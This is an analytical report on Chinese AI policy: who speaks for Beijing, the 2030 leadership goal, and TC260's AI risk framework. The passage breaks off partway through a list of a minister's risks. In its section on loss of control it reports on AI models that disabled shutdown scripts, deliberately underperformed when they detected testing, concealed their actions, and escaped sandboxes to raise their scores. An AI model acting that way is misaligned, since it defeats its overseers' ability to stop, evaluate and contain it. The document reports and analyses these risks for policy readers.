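# China's official concern about AI risk and its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030

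## Who speaks for China on AI, and what their words count for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the aim that China become the world's main artificial intelligence (AI) innovation centre by 2030. Chinese officials also warn that AI could escape human control, threaten political stability and disrupt employment. China and the United States do most of the world's advanced AI development, so how Beijing weighs this aim against these risks matters well beyond China.

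Foreign readers usually see both the concern about AI risk and the aim to lead the world by 2030 introduced with "China says". The speaker may be the cabinet, an intelligence service, a standards committee or a professor, and the text may be a law or a reply to a journalist.

### The bodies and what they want

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, Sheehan writes that the Communist Party holds the real political power and steers state bodies through reporting lines or Party committees inside them. Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, set direction and approve what others draft. The State Council issues the big development plans, including the 2017 plan and AI Plus, the 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy. Bodies one level below the State Council issue almost all the regulations.

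China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which wrote and enforces the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years it cared chiefly about "content security", which meant keeping new AI products from disrupting existing controls on what people see online. In the last two years or so, it has also become concerned about psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission that Xi once chaired and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs, which gives it close access to the top leadership.

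TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC. It publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. Xinhua's official notice of the latest version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists a CAC technical centre among the drafters, alongside research institutes and companies.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service, active abroad and at home. It guards political security, meaning Party rule and the state's political system. In April 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, set out six categories of threat to China, which Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarised as foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the great-power technology contest. An official concerned with these threats will think first about who might use a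 chatbot against the state.

Two economic bodies want AI put to use. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, leads the work of carrying out AI Plus. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently also asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though Sheehan notes that this role is not public and its effectiveness is unclear. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial applications and much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules.

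The Ministry of Science and Technology led implementation of the 2017 plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had only a marginal role at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. Since a reorganisation in 2023, the science ministry has served as the office of a Party commission on science and technology. It advises the leadership on where the science is heading and has little direct role in domestic rules. The foreign ministry presents China's position abroad and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance.

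### Why ministries can sound different

Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, sorts these bodies into a "control" side (the MSS and the CAC) and a "speed" side (the NDRC and MIIT). The sorting is useful, but it can make what is mostly a division of labour look like a dispute. The leadership asks for both development and security, and each body talks about the one it is responsible for. Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, notes that a Party plenum made coordinating the two a principle for the current five-year plan.

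*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from MIIT's think tank CAICT, treats protection as a core that must sit inside the "flywheel" of development if industry is to grow well. Chen's September 2026 essay on AI risk is very different in tone, starting from hostile forces and fabricated videos of leaders. Yet Chen's remedies, in Lee's summary, were stronger Party leadership, tighter data governance, better monitoring and home-grown technology. He did not ask for slower development, so neither text departs from the leadership's line.

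The division is also less clear in practice. MIIT co-issued the content-labelling rules, and the CAC, supposedly on the side of control, supervises the framework that covers frontier risks. The CAC and the NDRC also co-signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a policy to get large models into factories. Ethics review began as a project of the science ministry, but MIIT led the ten agencies that issued trial measures for AI in April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

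Agencies may still be rivals, though Sheehan warns that turf wars in Beijing are very hard to see from outside. One had a visible result. The National Data Administration, which the government created under the NDRC in 2023, took some power over data from the CAC, which had been more interested in regulating data than in promoting its use. Such a transfer is better evidence of a change in priorities than a difference in tone between two essays.

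### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, these roughly mean protection from accidents and protection from enemies, respectively, so translators have to choose between them.

The opening principle of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses the word *anquan* (安全) five times in one sentence. The first three uses are in calls for a cooperative outlook on *anquan*, equal weight on development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重), and prevention of AI *anquan* risks. The official English of the matching passage in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* translates the first two as "security", while the English headings of version 3.0 translate the third phrase as "AI safety risks". The official English therefore uses two different words for a term that the Chinese repeats within one sentence.

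Whether *anquan* is translated as "safety" or "security" matters most where the word is paired with development. "Equal weight on development and safety" sounds like an AI company promising to test its models as carefully as it builds them. "Equal weight on development and security" is about the state, and includes Party rule, control of information and dependence on foreign suppliers. The rest of the document supports this wider reading. TC260's list of AI *anquan* risks includes both models that deceive their evaluators, which English speakers would call a safety problem, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips, which they would not.

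Other translators have rendered *anquan* differently. China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, described the first version as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". A set of industry commitments from July 2025, reproduced in ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), has a single *anquan* in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English one.

Analysts disagree about how much this matters. When 17 Chinese companies signed an AI *anquan* pledge in December 2024, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a strong similarity to international thinking on catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of the 17 had also contributed to a CAC standard whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". That is a good reason not to read *anquan* as "safety" in the narrow sense, but it doesn't show that the signatories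 were indifferent to AI going out of control, since the word covers both concerns. A more telling term is *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", which appears in the framework's fifth principle together with the demand that AI always remain under human control.

### Four technical terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer may still keep the training data private. Chinese companies have increasingly promoted open-weight releases. TC260 warns that users may remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy already in circulation.

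An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. For example, an agent might search a train timetable, buy a ticket and update the user's calendar, while a chatbot might only suggest a train.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes three degrees of it, which it calls deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Chinese texts use the same term, *shikong*, across much of that range. TC260 applies it to misbehaving agents, and elsewhere lists the possibility that AI as a whole escapes human control. An official who warns of *shikong* may therefore mean a factory agent that ignores a stop command or something far larger, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text.

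### What each kind of text can prove

*Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) quotes Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, as saying that the authority of an official comment depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. This is political authority, which is separate from legal force. The first four rows of the table below are ranked by legal force and the other six by political authority, both from highest to lowest. Politically, a Party decision outranks everything in the table, including laws, but companies cannot look up their duties in one.

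| Kind of text | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A lasting obligation or power | How strictly officials will apply it |
| Binding measure from the CAC or a ministry | What companies must do now | Why the leaders wanted it |
| Mandatory standard | The exact technical requirement | Anything but intent, while still a draft |
| Voluntary framework | Which risks official experts take seriously | That any company complies |
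| Party decision | Priorities the whole leadership has endorsed | A specific duty for a company |
| Leader's speech | The direction officials must follow | Budgets, deadlines or enforcement |
| Minister's signed essay | How one ministry sees its task | That other ministries share its emphasis |
| Spokesperson's answer | The diplomatic position that day | A change in domestic rules |
| State media commentary | An argument the authorities tolerate or favour | That the government has adopted it |
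| Adviser's remark | A view present in policy circles | Policy |

China has no comprehensive AI law. According to Li's *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* (2026), the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, introduced an AI security framework for the first time. Scholars have drafted general AI laws, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that these drafts have no legal effect and that most AI regulation consists of separate measures for particular technologies.

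A standard can shape Chinese chatbots more directly than a speech does when a binding rule requires companies to meet it. Companies must file their models with the CAC before launch and meet its standards. China Media Project reports that one of these standards calls for safeguards against 31 risks and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the developer must update at least monthly.

"Opinions" (意见), a common type of policy document, are easy to overrate. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy that tracks Chinese policy, called them high-level opinions that lay the groundwork for regulation. That description fits this type of document better than the one in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which reported them as rules that require developers to detect and block improper agent behaviour. A mandatory national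 standard on agent safety would bind developers in detail, but it is still being drafted.

Readers can, by contrast, dismiss the AI Safety Governance Framework too quickly. Sheehan reports that its list of risks now serves as the roadmap for batches of new technical standards, so it has some value as a forecast of rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first version as a toolbox rather than a new hard law, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) took the second as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. On that evidence, the framework does not prove what the Politburo thinks.

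Party decisions and State Council directives carry the collective authority of the central leadership, according to *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, a study of nearly 5,000 central directives from 1978 to 2017. Some set firm limits for local officials, while others are deliberately vague to leave room for experiment. A vague directive on AI may therefore be deliberate rather than a sign that the leaders are undecided. The audience also matters for Xi's speeches. China Media Project's *When Does Xi Get a Byline* (2025) found that the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, treats texts for domestic readers and texts for foreigners as separate categories. A warning to Party officials is better evidence of what he expects them to act on than a warning to foreigners.

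The timing of ministers' essays can mislead. Chen's appeared on the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, just as Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) covered the two together. But China's annual cybersecurity week, which opened around the same time, explains the date at least as well. Chen had also published a signed article in a CAC magazine around the opening of the previous year's cybersecurity week, in mid-September 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*).

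The foreign ministry's answers that same week show how quoting only one statement can make Beijing look either scornful or worried. On 14 September the spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked about the American calls, said that fear-mongering would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A day later, he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Both statements are authoritative in Miller's sense because the ministry holds both positions, but neither changed a rule.

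Citations of Chinese commentary need to name the outlet, because outlets differ in standing. An editorial in the *People's Daily* represents the Party's Central Committee. Lee attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Chinese state media, and NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* shows that it came from the *Global Times*, which is also state-backed but whose editorials do not have the same standing.

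Statements by advisers, even eminent ones, are the weakest evidence of China's official position. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, among others, with building China's AI safety association. All three have access to policymakers, and a writer could cite any of them to show what "China" believes.

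## What it means to lead the world in AI by 2030

The State Council completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. China Justice Observer's law database still lists the plan as valid. The plan sets three deadlines, six numerical targets for industry, and legal and safety targets, though summaries often mention only the aim of leading the world by 2030.

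In the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, the goal is that by 2030 China's AI "theories, technologies, and applications should achieve world-leading levels", making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese is a little softer because it has 总体 ("generally" or "overall") before "world-leading". The law database's English summary includes this word, but DigiChina's translation omits it. Chinese also has no articles, so the second phrase (世界主要人工智能创新中心) could also mean "a major world AI innovation centre". On that reading, China could meet the goal without overtaking the United States.

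The table below sets out the targets for each date.

| By | Level of AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws, ethics and safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and applications leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, plus the ability to assess and control AI security |
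| 2030 | World-leading theories, technologies and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

The 2030 target for related industries is ten times the target for the core AI industry, so quoting either figure without saying which industries it covers can mislead readers. All six figures are absolute amounts, so China could pass every one and still have a smaller AI industry than the United States.

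The last column shows that caution was part of the plan from the start. In the opening chapter, the State Council warned that AI could change the structure of employment, violate privacy and unsettle both law and international relations. It called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. A later chapter told officials to build an early-warning system for AI security, supervise applications, hold designers accountable, and develop tests for risk and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system acts as it does). It told them to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan also called for international study of "robot alienation", an early concern similar to today's worry about loss of control.

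But the State Council attached no condition to the three steps, so missing a date for safety assessment would not hold back the technology targets due the same year. The chapter on law covers rules "that promote the development of AI", so the drafters saw regulation mainly as something a healthy industry needs. The legal targets are also loose. China has no general AI law, but the separate measures it has issued since then could plausibly count as the "initial establishment" due by 2025.

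### Four kinds of leadership

A country could lead in AI by having the most capable models, the widest use, the largest industry, or the most influence over the world's rules and standards for AI. It could be first in one of these and well behind in another.

The 2017 plan covers all four kinds of leadership. The State Council wanted breakthroughs in brain-inspired and autonomous systems, AI used throughout production, government and defence, and an AI industry that led the world in competitiveness. It also encouraged Chinese companies to lead the writing of international standards and to take Chinese technical standards abroad. The 2030 goal does not specify which kind of leadership officials should put first if they can't achieve them all.

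Later documents put much more weight on use. In AI Plus, the State Council (2025) set targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for the adoption rate (普及率) of "applications such as" new-generation smart terminals and AI agents. These targets are easy to misread as the share of companies, or of the economy, that will use AI. Georgetown University's English translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese term is the same for both.

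The State Council's examples of smart terminals include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. It did not specify whether the rate is a share of people, households, companies or devices sold, which greatly affects how hard the target is to reach. If the rate is a share of phones in use, much of the increase could come from people replacing old handsets, but if it is a share of companies that run AI agents, 90% would be extraordinary.

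Local officials have adopted the 2030 target of more than 90% anyway. Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), an AI plan for a large city in south-western China, repeats it and adds a local goal of 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the "intelligent economy".

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, discusses AI far more than the previous plan did. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of short essays on the plan, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The AI chapters, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, begin with computing power, models and data, then cover the use of AI in industry, services and government, and end with regulation and international cooperation.

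In a separate section on regulation, the planners called for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, a clearer division of liability among developers, operators and users, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. They also wanted security monitoring, early warning and emergency response. As in 2017, these tasks accompany the development goals and do not limit them.

None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI. The closest is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which the planners expect to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. They labelled this figure "anticipatory", while their targets for carbon emissions and grain capacity are "binding".

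### Whether the 2030 goal still stands

Neither the AI chapters of the five-year plan nor the 2030 targets in AI Plus repeat the phrase about the world's primary AI innovation centre. The plan still uses the language of leadership, but now applies it to the use of AI in industry. In 2017 the State Council wanted China to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology". The new plan calls for seizing "the commanding heights of industrial artificial intelligence applications", in the words of China Daily's *Shanghai emerges as international research and development hub* (2026). EUCLERA's translation has "strategic advantages" instead of "commanding heights", which obscures the similarity to the 2017 wording. The phrase came from the Party's recommendations for the plan, as quoted by Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the *Global Times*.

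Other leadership goals are broader or narrower than the 2017 one. The five-year plan's goal for science and technology in general is "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", which allows for sharing the lead. MIIT, in its opinions on AI in manufacturing, wants a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

Outside observers mostly think China still holds the ambition it set out in 2017. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, presents AI Plus as a continuation of that year's strategy. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to support the bid to lead in AI and other advanced technologies. It quotes the researcher Meicen Sun as saying that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers still saw themselves as catching up. These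 observers are probably right about the ambition, since the 2017 plan remains in force and nothing in the newer documents lowers its goal. But the 2017 phrase is no longer Beijing's current wording, and the newer documents are more specific about where China hopes to win.

### Where China stands in 2026

Industry size is the easiest to check. MIIT minister Li Lecheng put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2017 plan's target for 2025 and already above its target for 2030. The comparison is rough because the ministry may not be counting the same things the State Council meant in 2017, before chatbots were a business.

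Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports that the industry grew 40% in 2025, according to an estimate by CAICT, MIIT's think tank. CAICT also counted more than 6,600 AI companies in China in June 2026, 15% of the world total. That share does not show that China dominates the industry, though a count of companies is a crude measure because one large laboratory can matter more than a thousand small firms.

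Official figures for AI use are all around 30%. Li said that more than 30% of manufacturers above a minimum turnover had adopted AI by the end of 2025. CGTN's *MIIT minister* (2026) omits the turnover condition and gives the figure as 30% of manufacturing firms, which is a bigger claim because small workshops are probably slower to adopt AI. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports that AI had reached more than 30% of major large and medium-sized enterprises by July 2026. These figures are shares of companies, so they do not show how close China is to the AI Plus target of 70%.

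China is ahead of the United States on some measures and behind on others. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, notes in DigiChina's forum that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while commercial services have approval in only six American ones. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China cites CAICT data that put cloud use at about 28% in China and about 60% in the United States. Cloud use may matter more for AI Plus, because a company without its own AI chips usually has to rent computing power through the cloud.

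Official statistics are much less useful for judging who has the most capable models. MIIT's figure of more than 10 billion global downloads for Chinese open-source models shows that they are popular, but models can be popular because they are free and good enough. China Daily (2026) reports that China's computing capacity for AI reached 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025, or 1,590 quintillion calculations per second. That total does not show how many of the chips are powerful enough, or close enough together, to train a frontier model.

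In 2017 the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. Chips are still a weak point. Schaefer writes that making better ones is now an engineering problem that the state can do little to speed up. It can reduce waste, however, so the five-year plan aims to send computing work to underused data centres, stop local governments from building unnecessary ones and move companies onto large cloud platforms.

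Beijing also wants its developers to depend less on foreign hardware. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes official pressure on AI companies to use Chinese chips. It adds that three leading Chinese developers, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, face accusations of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another's outputs. If the accusations are true, they suggest that these developers are following closely, because distillation can bring a model near the level of the one it copies but is a poor way to pass it. Chorzempa reports that people commonly describe Chinese laboratories as "fast followers", and the evidence on chips and distillation fits that description.

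Influence over AI rules is harder to measure. The five-year plan calls for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an AI platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure programme), and an international centre for AI applications. As of June 2026, officials were still preparing the organisation, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

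In July 2026 Xi gave a keynote on global AI governance, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that this was the first time he had attended the conference in person, and interprets the speech as part of a challenge to American dominance. On the same day the NDRC and other departments published an international cooperation plan, whose eight areas include data, access to computing power and open-source development (Shanghai government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference describes it as a place for Beijing to pitch a different model of AI development to the world.

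So far this is mostly an offer. China will have influence over the rules when other governments adopt its standards or take disputes to its organisation. Developing countries seem most likely to do so, because China promises in both AI Plus and the five-year plan to help them build up their own AI.

### Diffusion or general intelligence

Many analysts think Beijing wants diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use, and has little interest in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no settled definition, but the term usually means a system that could match people at most intellectual work.

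A good deal of evidence supports this. The State Council set dated percentage targets for the use of AI but no comparable target for the ability of models. When the State Council released AI Plus, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre under the NDRC, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for deployment, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). Some business leaders express similar views. Huanqiu quotes Yang Yuanqing, chairman of the computer maker Lenovo, as saying that AI has moved from a "first half" of training large models to a "second half" of using them at scale. Lenovo sells AI computers, so he would benefit from such a shift.

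Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, makes the most careful version of the argument in DigiChina's forum. She notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI, while the five-year plan only encouraged exploring pathways towards it. To her, this suggests that officials have a long-term research interest in AGI but did not think it pressing enough for the annual report. She adds that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates as "general-purpose" AI. In her view, that describes a tool with many uses, whereas American definitions stress human-like intelligence.

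The point about the word is weaker than the point about the two plans. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated the same passage of the draft plan as "artificial general intelligence", so China's state news agency was willing to use the American term. Costigan herself notes that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has publicly said he hopes to create AGI.

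Other parts of the documents go beyond diffusion. In AI Plus, the State Council called for new model architectures, better training methods and faster breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology". The five-year plan provides for feasibility studies on building such clusters. Developers need very large clusters to train frontier models, but they can also use them to serve many ordinary users. In February 2026, Premier Li Qiang called for advancing innovation, industrial growth and application together, according to Xinhua (2026).

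A Chinese company can pursue AGI without the state setting a target for it. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in the forum that the five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes on state-funded projects. A company in Liang's position could use that freedom to work on general intelligence, but a shortage of chips and demand from customers could also push it towards cheaper models. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues that, with computing power scarce, giving away a model and competing on efficiency is a rational strategy that also happens to suit the state.

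Chorzempa disputes the view that the United States is racing to develop AI while China focuses on spreading its use. He writes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also promotes adoption and open-source models, and that China's five-year plan repeatedly calls for officials to "accelerate" both development and use. He thinks the larger difference is that the state plays a much more active role in China, especially in the effort to replace American chips.

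On balance, Beijing's priority is the widespread use of AI, but it has left open the option of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Officials have numerical targets for AI use but, so far, only an instruction to explore AGI. This could change quickly. If the feasibility studies led to a state-backed cluster for training frontier models, it would be very hard to argue that China is not racing to build AGI.

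### Which kinds of leadership conflict with caution

Concern about AI risk conflicts most with the aim to lead when a country wants the most capable models. A developer trying to be first has to build systems whose failures nobody has yet seen, and it may lose the lead if a rule makes it stop for tests. If China aims to lead in this sense, it can't be very cautious in developing its most advanced models unless its competitors are cautious too.

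China could put AI into wide use without taking the risks of training more advanced models. Factories and public offices could reach the AI Plus targets with models that engineers have already tested for a year or two. The dangers of wide use come from scale, since more AI agents means more chances for them to ignore a command or misuse a tool. Officials also worry about jobs, and under AI Plus they are instructed to steer innovation towards work that creates employment.

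A large AI industry need not depend on having the most advanced models either. CAICT attributes 55% of China's AI industry to applications, and a company can sell inspection software to steel mills without owning the world's best model. Caution may even increase China's influence over AI rules, because other governments have more reason to accept safety standards from a country that visibly applies them at home.

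Open-weight models help China spread its technology and win influence abroad, even if they are not the best in the world. But TC260's warning that their safeguards can be stripped out becomes more serious as the models improve. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan does not prevent companies such as Alibaba from keeping their models closed. If Chinese developers reach the frontier and continue to release all their models openly, however, the policy of spreading Chinese technology will also spread the risks of frontier models.

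## What Chinese officials count as an AI risk

On 14 September 2026, TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a long official catalogue of AI risks. One of them is that users will strip the safeguards out of open-weight models. A day earlier, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay listing six AI risks. The CAC supervises the framework and runs the magazine that published the essay, but the two lists differ a good deal. The framework raises the risk of AI slipping out of human control several times, but Chen doesn't mention it in any of his six.

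### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by source. Inherent risks (内生) come from flaws in the technology, such as a model's tendency to invent facts (hallucination). The technology includes the model, the training data, and the chips and software that run it. Application risks (应用) arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously, such as when an attacker types instructions in everyday language and an AI system carries out a complex cyberattack. Derivative risks (衍生) are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The official English headings use "secondary" for 衍生 in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures.

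Wen Yuheng, a law professor who explained the framework in a state television interview, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), classes disruption of employment as a derivative risk. The same class includes damage to the environment and, at its extreme, the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether. Job disruption and loss of control are two of the worries that foreign readers most often hear from Beijing.

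The application class also covers AI agents and robots that go wrong without anyone misusing them, which its definition doesn't make clear. An agent might misread its instructions, or a robot might injure someone because its sensors failed. TC260 gave agents and robots their own entries in version 3.0, which Wen sees as a sign of a structural shift in governance. He says people used to bring things from the physical world into the digital one, and now an agent's actions in software can also affect the physical world. To illustrate how serious such failures could become, TC260 describes a fleet of warehouse robots or driverless vehicles in which one machine goes out of control (失控) and the failure spreads to the rest.

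Some of the technical entries in TC260's safety catalogue also suit Chinese industry. The committee says that the makers of closed models, which outsiders cannot download, set the safety rules alone, that outsiders struggle to audit those rules, and that users cannot adjust them. These criticisms are fair, and the committee also lists the weaknesses of open models. But the best-known closed models are American, and Chinese developers promote open ones.

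### Grading, agents and legal status

TC260 grades how serious a risk is separately from its class, based on the setting in which people use an AI system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Officials and companies are then meant to match their countermeasures to the grade. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a column on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that there are five grades and that individual industries will have more detailed rules. A model would presumably get a low grade for suggesting recipes and a much higher one for helping to run a province's electricity grid.

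Level of intelligence is one of TC260's three factors, so a more capable model should get a higher grade even in the same job. The column therefore slightly overstates the contrast when it says the American debate is about how powerful a model is, whereas China regulates what AI does. Unlike a scale based only on capability, TC260's can also give a high grade to a fairly weak model if enough people use it somewhere sensitive.

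The appendix on agents is nine pages long, longer than the other two appendices combined. OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human must approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. These measures are well suited to the agent risks in the main text, which include stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals and tampered memory. They would do less about a model that reasons its way around a restriction, although having few permissions would still limit what an agent could do.

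The framework is not legally binding. Wen calls it a guide, but says regulators can still use it to assess companies. He also thinks companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers. Regulatory scrutiny is probably the stronger incentive in China, where AI services open to the public already have to pass government review. Officials familiar with the framework may ask a company that ignores it to explain why.

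### Loss of control in the three versions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed loss of control last among its risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. The heading placed the danger "in the future", and the entry described AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from humans. Version 1.0 had only two classes of risk, so it classified this scenario as a risk of applying AI, alongside phishing emails and leaked office data.

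In 2025 TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's level of intelligence to its list of risks and created the derivative class. It also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy application and "preventing loss of control", to the four at the front of the document. Loss of control had previously been the last item on the list of risks.

Version 3.0 keeps the principle and adds a warning in its preface about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This was a matter for the future in 2024, but TC260 now treats it as at least partly present, writing that AI "has already shown" (已显现) a self-accelerating trend of this kind. The committee is more cautious about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can predict and control, and says only that the question deserves attention and vigilance.

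In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, the same version cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the models or their developers.

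None of these cases requires an AI system to be self-aware or to want power. According to TC260, a model may break rules to complete its task. TC260's entry on autonomous cyberattacks likewise describes an agent that has a legitimate goal and forms the intention to attack while pursuing it. This account is much closer than the 2024 wording to how AI safety researchers elsewhere describe the problem, and it is probably a more useful change than the line about recursive self-improvement. It covers behavior that developers can test for, such as disabling a shutdown script, whereas there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

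A senior CAC official shared the concern of the committee's technical experts. On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the release, Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes (isolated test environments), evade safety limits and attack real systems outside, according to Outlook India. TC260's box lists almost the same behaviours.

TC260 has also widened the range of harms that call for prompt action. In 2024 these were threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), and a nearby passage calls only for research (研究) into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. The new version drops a line about safeguarding China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests" from its opening passage, but OhmyNews found respect for sovereignty in the appendix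 on trustworthy AI, next to a right not to have to take sides.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay is a different kind of document. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates its title as a call to build a strong "security barrier" for AI and to promote the technology's "sound and orderly" development. Before reaching any risk, Chen works through eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI and calls the technology a new arena for rivalry among major powers. Chen then gives six risks in this order:

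1. AI affects the whole environment for political security. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-made text and images, and networks of bots to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen connects this to how widely Chinese people now use AI, with more than 500 million users by June 2026.
2. AI transforms cyberattack and defence. It finds software flaws and helps to write malicious code much faster, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
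3. AI makes spying and leaks worse. Foreign intelligence agencies use it to gather and sift data, while careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products. Chen also criticises open-source agent tools such as one nicknamed "Lobster" (龙虾), popular in early 2026, because outsiders could take control of a user's device through them.
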